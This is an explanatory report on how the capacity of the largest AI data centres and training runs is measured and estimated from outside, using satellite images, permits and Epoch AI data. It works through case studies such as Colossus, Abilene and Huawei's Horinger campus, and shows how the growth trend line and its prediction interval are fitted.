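# Compute growth in the largest AI data centres and training runs: doubling times, trend lines and signs of unreported capacity

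## What is measured: capacity, training compute, power and doubling time

An AI data centre is a building or group of buildings full of chips specialised for the arithmetic AI models need. Companies use them to train new models and to run finished ones for customers. In September 2024 the largest had computing power equivalent to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. By November 2026 the largest had the equivalent of about 1.1 million. Both figures are estimates, because most owners publish little about what their sites contain. They come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps public databases of AI models, chips and data centres.

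Researchers fit trend lines to such estimates. A site far above the trend line, or a large stock of chips that no known site accounts for, might indicate unreported capacity. That inference works only if the figures being compared measure the same quantity, and the available figures measure several different ones.

### Operations and operations per second

In everyday use, "compute" can mean either a rate, like speed, or a total, like distance. Computing capacity is the peak number of floating-point operations (additions or multiplications of numbers with a decimal point) that a site's AI chips can do each second, written FLOP/s. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train one model, written FLOP.

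Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* illustrates the gap with a tablet. A 2024 iPad Pro does about 38 trillion operations a second. Training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 500 trillion trillion operations, or 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The tablet would need some 400,000 years. xAI used the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, which together peak at about 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, and the same division gives 29 days. No real run is that quick. As Epoch AI notes in its guide to estimating training compute, actual runs fall well short of peak, so an estimate has to include a utilisation rate:

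training compute = number of chips × peak rate per chip × utilisation × running time

At an illustrative utilisation of one third, the 29 days become 88. Capacity alone does not determine training compute, because a company can double the compute used to train a model by running the same chips for twice as long.

Errors of a factor of ten are easy to make and hard to notice in numbers this large. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI's Colossus had over 50 times the performance of Summit, the leading machine of 2019. But its footnote gives 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s for Colossus and 3.5 × 10^19 for Summit, a ratio of less than six. The Summit figure is evidently ten times too high.

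### Chips, clusters, data centres and training runs

A cluster is a set of chips networked so that they can work on one job. A data centre is the building that houses and powers the chips, and a campus is a group of data centres on one site. A training run is one job that uses some or all of a cluster for weeks or months to produce a model.

Datasets differ in how they define a building, a data centre and a campus. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings that share a hardware owner or operator as one data centre. Its rule of thumb for "nearby" is less than 10 km, the buildings need not share a network, and it does not distinguish between a building and a campus. Scollard's *Data Center Dataset Schema and Definitions* describes a commercial dataset from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that does separate campuses from data centres. Operators also differ in how they count. *About our Data*, from the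 directory Data Center Map, gives the example of a four-building campus that one company would market as a single data centre and another as four.

Pilz and colleagues considered four possible boundaries for an "AI supercomputer": a single building, a campus, a fixed radius of 2 or 5 miles, and no distance limit, provided the system could train a large model. They chose the campus because a single building would split some systems, a radius requires exact locations that they mostly lacked, and having no distance limit requires network details that owners almost never publish. A dataset with a 10 km rule can merge campuses that Pilz and colleagues would count separately, so the same hardware could be the largest system in one dataset but not in the other.

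The largest data centre need not be the largest training cluster. Several companies may share a site. For example, Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI (the current name of xAI), the coding-software firm Cursor and the AI developer Anthropic as users of Colossus 2 in Memphis. Part of a site may answer customers' requests while another part trains models. The network may also be too weak for a single large training job, although Pilz and colleagues count such sites anyway because an owner can upgrade the network for perhaps 10–20% of the whole system's cost.

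A training cluster can also be larger than any single site, because a company can link several campuses. It is unclear how common this is. According to Pilz and colleagues, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both trained large models across campuses, while Epoch AI calls the practice uncommon and says the demonstrations were smaller than the largest runs. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis ranks multi-campus systems alongside single campuses, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*. The size of the largest site is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the size of the largest training cluster.

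### The H100-equivalent

Google fills its sites with its own chips, called TPUs, Amazon uses its Trainium chips, and most others buy from Nvidia. To add these up, Epoch AI converts everything into H100-equivalents. It multiplies the number of chips of each type by that chip's peak rate, sums the results, and divides by the peak rate of one H100:

H100-equivalents = total peak rate in FLOP/s ÷ 1.979 × 10^15

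The divisor, 1,979 teraFLOP/s (trillion operations per second), is the H100's rate for 8-bit numbers. A chip can store each number in 32, 16 or 8 bits (binary digits), and using fewer bits makes calculation faster but less precise. Epoch AI uses the 8-bit rate because, to the best of its knowledge, most of the largest training runs now use that format.

Nvidia normally advertises rates "with sparsity", a mode that skips some of the zeros in a calculation and doubles the headline number, but most uses get no benefit from it. The specification list in Together AI's *NVIDIA H100* shows 3,958 teraFLOP/s for 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI halves, and 1,979 for 16-bit numbers. Without sparsity, the rates are 1,979 for 8-bit numbers and about 989 for 16-bit numbers. Because 1,979 is both the 8-bit rate without sparsity and the 16-bit rate with it, confusing the two causes an error of a factor of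 two.

The choice of number format can change which of two machines ranks as larger. A sample entry in the documentation of Epoch AI's database of GPU clusters lists a 16-bit rate of 1.44 × 10^19 FLOP/s and a size of 7,283 H100-equivalents. Dividing the 16-bit rate by 1,979 teraFLOP/s, the H100's 8-bit rate, gives that size, so this older machine gains no speed from 8-bit numbers. It ranks below a cluster of 10,000 H100s in 8-bit operations but above it in 16-bit operations, where it is equivalent to about 14,600 H100s. The same documentation states that the H100-equivalent "isn't a well defined measurement" and works best for machines built since about 2021.

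Published comparisons sometimes mix formats too. Epoch AI's explainer puts the finished Stargate Abilene site, which Oracle runs for OpenAI in Texas, at more than 250 times the computing power of the cluster that trained GPT-4. The figure for GPT-4's cluster is based on 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips at 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s each, which is the A100's 16-bit rate. The A100 has no 8-bit floating-point mode, according to the reference table in *Hardware Assumptions and Units*. The figure for Abilene, 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, matches the site's 8-bit capacity. If Abilene's chips run 16-bit numbers at half their 8-bit speed, as the H100 does, the 16-bit ratio is nearer 130.

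Pilz and colleagues count 16-bit operations because 8-bit training was not widespread early in the period they studied. They also checked 8-bit operations and found the growth trends mostly consistent. The choice of format affects a single estimate much more than it affects the growth rate, provided the same rule applies to every estimate.

### IT power, facility power and planned power

Power is easier to observe from outside than chips are, so many estimates start with power. IT power is the electrical power available to the computers, including storage and network equipment. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and losses. Epoch AI estimates facility power by multiplying IT power by a ratio called peak power usage effectiveness (peak PUE), which it sets at 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better evidence. The PUE that companies often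 quote is instead an average based on energy use over time. Google's was 1.09 in 2025, and applying it to peak capacity would underestimate the size of a site's power connection.

Epoch AI's sample entry for Abilene in March 2026 lists 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of facility power. Average consumption at such sites is typically 60–80% of facility capacity, which would be 173–230 MW here. Any of these figures could correctly be reported as the site's power. Epoch AI also changed its headline measure. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that several sites would pass 1 GW of facility power during 2026, but Epoch AI's 2026 ranking uses IT power, which is lower by a factor of about 1.3.

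More power does not always mean more computing. These are Epoch AI's estimates for four of the largest sites in November 2026, with the last column worked out from the two before it:

| Site and chip owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceXAI) | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
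| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle) | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia (Microsoft) | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

New Carlisle is first by power and third by computing capacity, because its chips do fewer operations per watt.

All of those figures describe operating capacity. Ranking sites by planned capacity gives yet another order. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin is outside the current top five but would rank first once construction ends in 2028, with 2,263 MW of IT power. Large sites open building by building over months or years, and company announcements often give only the final figure.

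Developers also scale back their plans. Crusoe, for example, cut its Goodnight site in Texas from seven buildings to as few as three or four. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) tracks more than 350 proposals above 100 MW and expects half of them to go ahead, and half of those to reach their projected power, so it concludes that 25% of the planned power will see active use. This figure omits the power from sites that are built but fall short of their projections, so on Uptime's own assumptions the share should be somewhat higher if projects are similar in size. Even so, announced capacity is weak evidence of working capacity. Epoch AI's planned figures are more reliable than raw announcements because it includes a site only after construction has started and completion looks likely.

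### Doubling time

Suppose a quantity grows by the same factor g every year. After t years it has grown by g^t. It has doubled when g^t = 2, and taking logarithms of both sides gives t = ln 2 ÷ ln g. In months:

doubling time = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g

Four values of g come up repeatedly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power record for a single site doubles every ten months, or grows 2.3x a year. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5x a year. The record for computing capacity at one site has grown 3.3x a year on Epoch AI's fit, and the training compute of the largest models has grown about 5x a year.

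| Yearly factor | Doubling time | Growth over two years | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3x | 10 months | 5x | IT power of the largest site |
| 2.5x | 9 months | 6x | Computing power of chips sold per quarter |
| 3.3x | 7 months | 11x | Computing capacity of the largest site |
| 5x | 5 months | 25x | Compute of the largest training runs |

Doubling times make these rates look closer together than they are. Over two years, a quantity that doubles every seven months grows about twice as much as one that doubles every ten months. Rounded doubling times are also imprecise. "Seven months" could mean anything from 6.5 to 7.5 months, which is a yearly growth factor of between 3.0 and 3.6.

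Charts of such data normally use a logarithmic scale, on which each step up the axis multiplies the value by a fixed amount. On an ordinary scale, the sites of 2024 would lie flat along the bottom of any chart tall enough to show Colossus 2. On a logarithmic scale, growth by a constant factor is a straight line, and a change in the growth rate is a bend. Errors in the estimates are ratios, so an estimate that could be off by a factor of 1.4 either way has an error bar of the same length whether the site is small or enormous. Similarly, a site with twice the capacity that the trend line gives for its date is the same distance above the line in 2024 as in 2028.

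### Three meanings of "unreported"

People use "unreported capacity" loosely for three different situations.

Unlisted capacity is computing capacity missing from public datasets, but it is not necessarily hidden. Epoch AI's database of GPU clusters leaves out anything built after 2024 with fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents, so it would omit a new university cluster of 800 H100s even if the university described it on its website. Epoch AI estimates that its data-centre database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 78%, and notes that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount. Subtracting the chips at known sites from total chips sold gives a measure of unlisted capacity.

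Undisclosed capacity is capacity that its owner has not announced. Google uses most of its TPUs itself and says little about where they are, and Pilz and colleagues could locate fewer than 4% of them. Owners have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy, such as keeping competitors unsure of their position. Satellite images and building permits can help find undisclosed capacity without the owner's cooperation. While Epoch AI was searching images of New Albany, Ohio, for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre, it found Amazon and Microsoft sites it had not known about. Owners may also disclose only some details. The location of Stargate Abilene is public, but Epoch AI's count of 100,800 Nvidia B300 chips there is an estimate.

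Capacity is undeclared only if a rule required someone to report it and they did not. The clearest example is H100s that reach China without the export licence required by US law. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that Chinese companies may have smuggled more than 100,000 AI chips in 2024. Satellite images alone cannot show that capacity is undeclared, because a data centre full of smuggled chips looks like any other. Investigators also need to compare what is on the site with the licence or filing that should cover it.

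A site can fit one of these categories without fitting the others. Musk has posted several times about xAI's two Colossus sites, and each has at some point been the largest known data centre by computing capacity. Yet Epoch AI mentions in a footnote that xAI may have installed gas turbines before it received permits for them. If so, part of the power supply was undeclared for a time, even though the project was well known.

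## How the capacity of a single data centre is estimated from outside

The roof of a data centre hides its chips from satellites, but the cooling equipment usually stands outdoors, where researchers can count it. Because chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, researchers can use this count to estimate how much power the computers inside could draw, and then how many chips that power could run. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the organisation does this for the sites in its database.

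### Finding the site

Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports, social media, other databases and its own earlier research. These leads are often vague. For example, the researchers first learned of Amazon data centres in Mississippi from the New York Times, then read that some were in Madison County. They searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land, found large new buildings, and recognised the design from an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana.

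Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units with fans on top stand around the building or on its roof. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in a row beside it. A nearby substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States the substation is normally an open slab covered in electrical equipment, but in China it is often inside a building, with only the cables showing.

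Once the researchers have the location, they compare images from different dates to see when land clearing began, when the roofs went on and when construction ended. Free images are frequent enough for this but too coarse to show details of the cooling equipment. Counting the fans on a single cooling unit requires a commercial image with a resolution of 30 cm per pixel or better.

Permits and company documents provide some of the missing information. American data centres normally need an air quality permit for their diesel backup generators, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Owners often install enough generators to run the whole site at peak, in which case their total capacity is a good estimate of the site's power. But some install much less, and Epoch AI says this is increasingly true of the largest AI data centres. Permits also describe plans, which may change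 before construction.

### From fans to megawatts

The researchers focus on cooling because better evidence about power is often missing, as Epoch AI's Jean-Stanislas Denain explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. To estimate megawatts from cooling equipment, they collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a model to them. The model uses a unit's type and visible features, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor space, to predict how much heat it can remove.

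One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how this works. A satellite image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives them a combined capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. In this case the researchers could check the answer, because a permit states that the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, 3 gallons a minute corresponds to 4,396 watts of heat:

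144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%.

This is the capacity to remove heat, which is not quite the same as IT power. The cooling system also has to remove heat from lighting and power supplies, so Epoch AI divides by a "cooling overhead":

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Cooling capacity lies somewhere between IT power and facility power. Epoch AI assumes that Google's facility power is 1.2 times its IT power, so the Omaha building's IT power must be between 175 and 210 MW if the model is right.

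Misidentifying the equipment can make the estimate badly wrong. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers like those in Omaha, and the model gave 1.5 GW. That error was easy to catch because the figure was far too high for a building of that size, but a smaller error might have gone unnoticed.

The model also does not work for every building. Amazon's standard data centre can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips but has no obvious fans outside, so an analyst who relied on cooling alone could miss it. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as chips are packed more densely.

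### From megawatts to H100-equivalents

The next step is to divide the IT power by the power each chip needs. A chip's own rating is too low for this purpose, because the server around it contains other processors, memory and network equipment, and the building contains further computers that support the AI servers. The formula therefore includes two more factors:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

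For chips not made by Nvidia, Epoch AI combines the two overheads into a single multiplier of 1.74, which it takes from the specifications of an Nvidia server. A chip rated at 1,000 watts would then need 1,740 watts of IT power.

The researchers also need to know which chips are inside. If nobody has disclosed this, they look at which chips the owner was acquiring about three months before the building opened. For example, they assume that a Microsoft building that was running by the second quarter of 2025 contains Nvidia B200s, and that a Google building that opened in early 2026 contains a mix of two generations of TPU. The acquisition data come from a separate dataset of chip ownership. Parts of that dataset are based on the data centre research itself, so the researchers exclude those parts to avoid circular reasoning.

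Stargate Abilene shows how an error in power carries through to the final figure. The researchers had six estimates of facility power for each building, drawn from reported figures, cooling equipment and chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and the researchers settled on 147 MW. Facility power at Abilene is 1.4 times IT power, so 147 MW leaves 105 MW for the computers. The March 2026 entry mentioned earlier, with 206 MW of IT power and 100,800 B300 chips, works out at about 2.04 kW per chip. Each B300 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. The rest is arithmetic:

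| Facility power per building | IT power | B300 chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 139 MW (lowest estimate) | 99 MW | 49,000 | 121,000 |
| 147 MW (chosen estimate) | 105 MW | 51,000 | 128,000 |
| 190 MW (highest estimate) | 136 MW | 66,000 | 166,000 |

The same percentage error passes through every column. If the chips were of a different type, the last two columns would change as well.

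Epoch AI also publishes a cost for each site, but this cannot be used to check the site's size. Epoch calculates the cost by multiplying IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt, so if the power is wrong, the cost is wrong by the same factor.

### How large the errors are

According to Epoch AI, its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For a site estimated at 500 MW, that means a range of 357 to 700 MW.

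Judging by product specifications alone, the errors could be even larger, because the same cooling unit can remove up to twice as much heat as the model predicts, or as little as half, depending on how the operator runs it. The researchers have not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where they learned the true cooling capacity, the model was almost exactly right, and in other cases it gave between 77% and 118% of a reference value, such as an estimate based on the number of chips. However, they had adjusted the model using this reference data, so the close agreement is weaker evidence of how accurate the model would be at a new site, especially one in a country with different equipment.

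The factor of 1.4 applies only to the power estimate, and assuming the wrong chips can add further error when power is converted into computing capacity. Among the four large American sites compared earlier, capacity per megawatt ranged from 790 to 1,240 H100-equivalents, a factor of almost 1.6. Mistaking Amazon's chips for Nvidia's could therefore cause a bigger error than the cooling model usually does. The power estimate is probably the largest source of error when the owner is known and buys mainly one type of chip, but the assumption about chips may matter more if the owner is unknown or uses several types.

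If the owner discloses the number and type of chips, the analyst can skip most of these steps and multiply the number of chips by the per-chip rate on the manufacturer's data sheet. Errors in estimating cooling capacity and overheads then do not affect the result. This is why *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch AI's June 2026 analysis of the record for a single site, describes the estimates for Colossus 1 and 2 as more confident than most.

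Even when an owner discloses a chip count, the figure can be ambiguous. Nvidia's GB200 is a unit that contains two B200 chips, so "50,000 GB200s" could mean 50,000 chips or 100,000. The researchers find that people usually mean the lower number, but check other sources each time. The owner may also announce chips before they are running. For an early stage of Colossus 2, the researchers took the number of chips from Elon Musk's posts, then checked images to see whether the gas turbines and batteries that would power them looked ready. According to site notes quoted by 404 Media, they concluded that 110,000 chips were operational. At 2.5 H100-equivalents each, that was about 275,000 H100-equivalents.

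### What satellite images show at Ajman and Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares satellite images with public claims about two sites, one under construction and one in operation. Its author had helped to analyse images for Epoch AI's database, so the study is not a fully independent test of the method.

The first site is a 100 MW facility in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The data centre company Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground there, and a free satellite image from the day before supports this, showing the site's outline and disturbed soil. On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was still only nearing completion in August. The author acknowledges that Khazna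 may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, and later gave December 2026 for the first phase. If the later date is right, a dataset based on the first announcement would have counted this capacity at least 15 months too early.

The second site is Colossus 1 in Memphis, where the images helped to estimate power capacity. The local utility had published the capacity of one small substation, 8 MW, and the planned capacity of a larger one, 150 MW. The images showed a third substation about the size of the second, which implied another 150 MW of capacity. The utility's own figures for the three were 8, 142 and 150 MW, a total of 300 MW. The estimate was close because the utility had already published the capacity of a similar substation on the same site. Epoch AI's estimates from cooling equipment were much less precise,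 ranging from about 200 to 500 MW.

Images can also show whether an owner has kept to a permit, if the permit covers something outdoors. According to the study, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines in Memphis, but photographs taken from an aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35. The company began removing the extra turbines after complaints from the public. A satellite image from October showed 12, fewer than the 15 permanent turbines xAI was by then approved to run.

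No image of a finished building can show its chips, server racks or indoor cooling equipment. The author also could not tell how fast the fans were turning, so the images gave the capacity of the cooling system but not how much of it was in use. A nearby substation might serve a different customer. Images taken before the roof was built can give some information about the interior. The author suggests that the foundations might show how many rows of racks the owner planned.

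Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that these gaps limit how useful satellite images are for tracking computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, chips are invisible from above, but images can still be used to check construction progress and make broad estimates of power. Both positions fit the evidence from Ajman and Memphis. The images showed that a construction claim was misleading, but could not have shown whether Colossus contained 100,000 or 200,000 chips.

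A more serious limit for finding unreported capacity is that somebody has to know where to look. The study finds satellite images poorly suited to discovering data centres, because the buildings can look too generic and smaller sites may occupy ordinary commercial premises. Epoch AI's Mississippi search succeeded after a news report had narrowed it to one county. The author proposes testing whether thermal images, which show heat from roofs and cooling equipment, would help, and notes that a satellite launched in March 2026 can take them at a resolution of 3.5 metres.

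### Testing the method on Huawei's site at Horinger

Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips, has built a data centre campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Its capacity is harder to estimate than that of Abilene or Colossus because less is public about what is inside. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the campus has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, about 7% of Colossus 2's.

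Cottier and Bye began by working out which buildings were likely to contain AI chips. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, but those in the North zone have far fewer cooling towers on their roofs. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, so they concluded that the North zone was unlikely to house powerful AI chips and left it out. That left four buildings that looked complete, with enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

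They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. Some images showed water vapour over a cooling tower, and others showed coloured "ghosts" of the fans. These ghosts appear because a satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a moving blade shows up in several places. By August 2026 three of the four buildings had shown such signs, and Cottier and Bye expected the fourth to start by December.

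These signs give only approximate dates. One building did not appear to be fully operational on 5 March 2026 but did on 12 May, so it could have started at any time in between. When the largest sites are growing 3.3x a year, dating a site three months late has the same effect on a trend line as getting its capacity wrong by a factor of 1.35.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the site's entry in the database, gives 170 MW for the three running buildings and 216 MW for all four, well below 286 MW. The gap is probably due to the entry's use of a reported rack occupancy rate of about 76%, since 76% of 286 MW is 217 MW. But this rate is an average for the whole Horinger New Area, a development zone with many data centres. If Huawei had filled all its racks, the estimate for the three buildings would rise from 81,000 H100-equivalents to about 107,000.

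The researchers also compared their power estimate of 286 MW with other equipment on the site. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish news report on the research, gives 304 MW for the substation and 230 MW for the backup generators. Both are reasonably close to the estimate, but they are loose checks because a substation powers the cooling as well as the computers, and backup generators do not always cover the full load.

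The type of chip also has to be inferred, because the images cannot show which chips the servers contain. Huawei's documents indicate that the campus uses servers designed mainly for training and running large models. Cottier and Bye took estimates of Huawei's chip sales over time and assumed that chips went into service four months after sale. From this they estimated that the three buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Huawei's disclosures suggest that a 910C does about 76% as many operations per second as an H100, so the 910Cs account for almost all of the 81,000 H100-equivalents.

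The sales figures behind this have some support. Cottier and Bye cite an estimate that Huawei had sold about 1.5 million of the two chips by the end of March 2026. SemiAnalysis put shipments of all Ascend chips at 507,000 in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Another quarter at the 2025 rate would bring the total to about 1.5 million. However, the two estimates may share sources, and even a correct national total would not show how many chips went to Horinger.

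Official figures provide another, ambiguous check. According to ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026), documents from the Horinger New Area list 146,000 petaflops of AI computing installed across the zone. (One petaflop is 10^15 operations per second.) The estimate for Huawei's campus is 160,000 petaflops in 8-bit operations, more than the official total for the zone. If the officials counted 16-bit operations and the Ascend chips do those at half the speed, the campus would have 80,000 petaflops, or 55% of the total, which is plausible. If they counted 8-bit operations, either the estimate is too high or the official figure is out of date or incomplete.

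Cottier and Bye give a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents for Horinger. If errors in the power estimate are within a factor of 1.4 in 80% of cases and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, they would be within a factor of about 1.54 in 90% of cases. These errors alone would then give a 90% interval of 53,000 to 125,000 and account for only about 40% of the variance. Most of the uncertainty therefore seems to come from the later steps, such as estimating which chips Huawei installed and how many racks it filled.

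Horinger is much smaller than Colossus 2 anywhere in this interval, with 3% of its capacity at the bottom and 13% at the top. Horinger's rank within China is much less certain. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) puts another site in Inner Mongolia at 123,000 H100-equivalents, which is about 50% more than Horinger's central estimate but within Horinger's interval.

Horinger has about 18% of Colossus 2's IT power but only 7% of its computing capacity. Each megawatt supports about 480 H100-equivalents at Horinger and 1,180 at Colossus 2. Applying Colossus 2's ratio to Horinger's power would give about 200,000 H100-equivalents, two and a half times the actual estimate. The gap in capacity per megawatt may grow as the Horinger campus expands. Epoch AI projects that one more building, due in early 2028, will increase the site's IT power by over 60% but its computing capacity by only about 36%.

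### Whether New Carlisle or Colossus 2 is the largest

Which site ranks as the world's largest also depends on the measure. In November 2026 Epoch AI ranked New Carlisle first by IT power, while it called Colossus 2 the world's largest AI data centre by computing capacity.

Neither lead is certain. New Carlisle's lead in power is 10%, much less than the usual error in a single estimate. If each site's error is independent and within a factor of 1.4 in 80% of cases, there is about a 60% chance that New Carlisle really has more IT power. Colossus 2's lead in computing capacity is 36%, which has about an 80% chance of being real under the same assumptions. Because xAI has disclosed chip counts for Colossus 2, its figure is probably more accurate than this assumes, which would make both leads somewhat more likely to be real. Assuming the wrong type of chip at New Carlisle could change its rank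 by computing capacity, but not its rank by power.

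## How the trend line for the largest data centre is fitted

Fitting a trend line for the largest data centre requires knowing which site led at each date and how much capacity it had. Epoch AI compiled these data in June 2026 and found that the record for computing capacity at one site had grown 3.3x a year since August 2024. Its published table is detailed enough for anyone to repeat the calculation and see which choices affect the result.

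### The record series

The database lists dated stages for each site, with an estimated capacity for each stage. To get the record series, Epoch AI sorts the stages of all sites by date and keeps a stage only if it is larger than every earlier one. For example, Stargate Abilene reached 510,000 H100-equivalents on 23 May 2026, but New Carlisle had already reached 690,000 in March, so this Abilene stage is not in the series. Nine stages pass this filter. The last two columns below are recalculations, and the final one shows each record divided by the value of the fitted line on the same date (the trend baseline).

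| Date | Site | H100-equivalents | Trend baseline | Multiple of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 Aug 2024 | Papillion (Google) | 80,000 | 93,000 | 0.86 |
| 2 Sep 2024 | Colossus 1 (SpaceXAI) | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1.00 |
| 17 Feb 2025 | Colossus 1 (SpaceXAI) | 200,000 | 173,000 | 1.16 |
| 23 Jun 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon) | 300,000 | 260,000 | 1.15 |
| 14 Oct 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 370,000 | 375,000 | 0.99 |
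| 23 Dec 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon) | 470,000 | 471,000 | 1.00 |
| 27 Feb 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 490,000 | 584,000 | 0.84 |
| 23 Mar 2026 | New Carlisle (Amazon) | 690,000 | 631,000 | 1.09 |
| 28 May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 | 782,000 | 0.97 |

The text of the analysis mentions ten past observations, but the table has nine. The difference does not seem to matter, because a line fitted to the nine rows matches the published line. Epoch AI dates the start of the trend to the launch of Colossus 1 in August 2024, but on 11 August that site had only 25,000 H100-equivalents and Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, was the largest. Colossus 1 took the lead three weeks later.

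### The regression

Since constant growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, the regression fits

ln(capacity) = a + b × t

where t is the time in years since 11 August 2024. It chooses a and b to minimise the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The formula for the slope is

b = sum of (t − mean t) × (ln capacity − mean ln capacity) ÷ sum of (t − mean t)²

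For the nine rows this is 4.27 ÷ 3.60, or 1.185. The yearly growth factor is e^1.185 = 3.27, which rounds to 3.3x, and the doubling time is 12 × 0.693 ÷ 1.185 = 7.0 months. The whole trend line is then

capacity = 93,000 × 3.27^t

This gives 7.1 million H100-equivalents for 8 April 2028, when Epoch AI's own line ends at 7.2 million. Rounding in the published rows probably explains the gap.

The line accounts for 98% of the variance in the logarithm of capacity. Much of this fit is to be expected, because a series of records can only rise, and almost any series that only rises will fit a rising line fairly well.

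The line is also slightly above the size of the largest known site on most dates. It is fitted to the dates when a site set a new record, and between those dates it keeps rising while the record stays the same. On 26 February 2026 the record was still the 470,000 that New Carlisle had reached two months earlier, about 20% below the line. Over the whole period, the record averaged about 12% below the line. Requiring a site to be above the line is therefore usually a slightly stricter test than requiring it to be larger than the largest known site.

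### The prediction interval

The shaded band on Epoch AI's chart is a 90% prediction interval, the range that should contain nine out of ten new records if the fitted model holds. The standard formula reproduces it. At time t, the upper edge is the line multiplied by the following factor, and the lower edge is the line divided by it:

exp(1.89 × 0.122 × √(1 + 1/9 + (t − 0.99)² ÷ 3.60))

The 0.122 is the typical scatter of the nine points around the line on the logarithmic scale, equivalent to about 13%. The 1.89 is the multiplier for 90% coverage when two unknowns are estimated from nine points. Under the square root, the 1 accounts for the scatter of the new record itself, and the 1/9 for uncertainty about the height of the line. The last term accounts for uncertainty about the line's slope and grows with distance from the average date of the data, early August 2025.

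The factor is 1.30 in June 2026. It rises to 1.33 by November 2026, which gives a range of 1.0 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents around a baseline of 1.3 million. By 1 January 2028 it reaches 1.46, which gives a range of 3.5 to 7.6 million.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the site's database entry, shows Colossus 2 reaching 1,112,000 H100-equivalents on 15 June 2026, four days after the analysis came out. The baseline for that day was 829,000 and the upper edge of the interval about 1,080,000, so the first new record was just above the interval. Epoch AI had expected this, since its schedule already had Colossus 2 reaching 1.1 million on 1 July. One record in twenty should fall above the interval anyway, so a single case proves little, but there are reasons to think the interval is too narrow.

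The formula estimates error only from the scatter of the points, so it misses errors that produce no scatter. If the researchers had underestimated every site by 20%, the points would fit a lower line equally well. This would matter when comparing the line with a chip count from an owner's own records, but not with another site estimated by the same method. The formula also assumes that growth continues at a constant rate and that each point's error is independent of the others. But the nine rows come from only five sites, and three of the rows are for New Carlisle. If the researchers have the wrong figure for its Trainium chips, all three rows are wrong in the same direction.

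The points are closer to the line than Epoch AI's error estimates suggest. Epoch AI expects the true capacity of a record holder to be within a factor of 1.3 of its estimate 80% of the time, and the true opening date to be within three months, which is equivalent to a factor of about 1.35 in capacity at growth of 3.3x a year. If the two errors are independent, each point should be within a factor of about 1.5 of its correct position 80% of the time, yet all nine points lie within a factor of 1.2 of the line. The estimates may be better than Epoch AI thinks, or the errors may be shared between sites. The filter may also hide some scatter, because an estimate that is far too low never becomes a record.

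### A thousand perturbed datasets

To measure the effect of these errors, Epoch AI ran 1,000 simulations. Each one randomly changed the capacity and date of every stage in the data, picked out the records again and fitted a new line. For record holders, the changes followed the error sizes just described. The changes were larger for all other sites because the researchers had studied them less closely. For those sites, 80% of the capacity changes were within a factor of 1.5, and 80% of the date changes were within six months.

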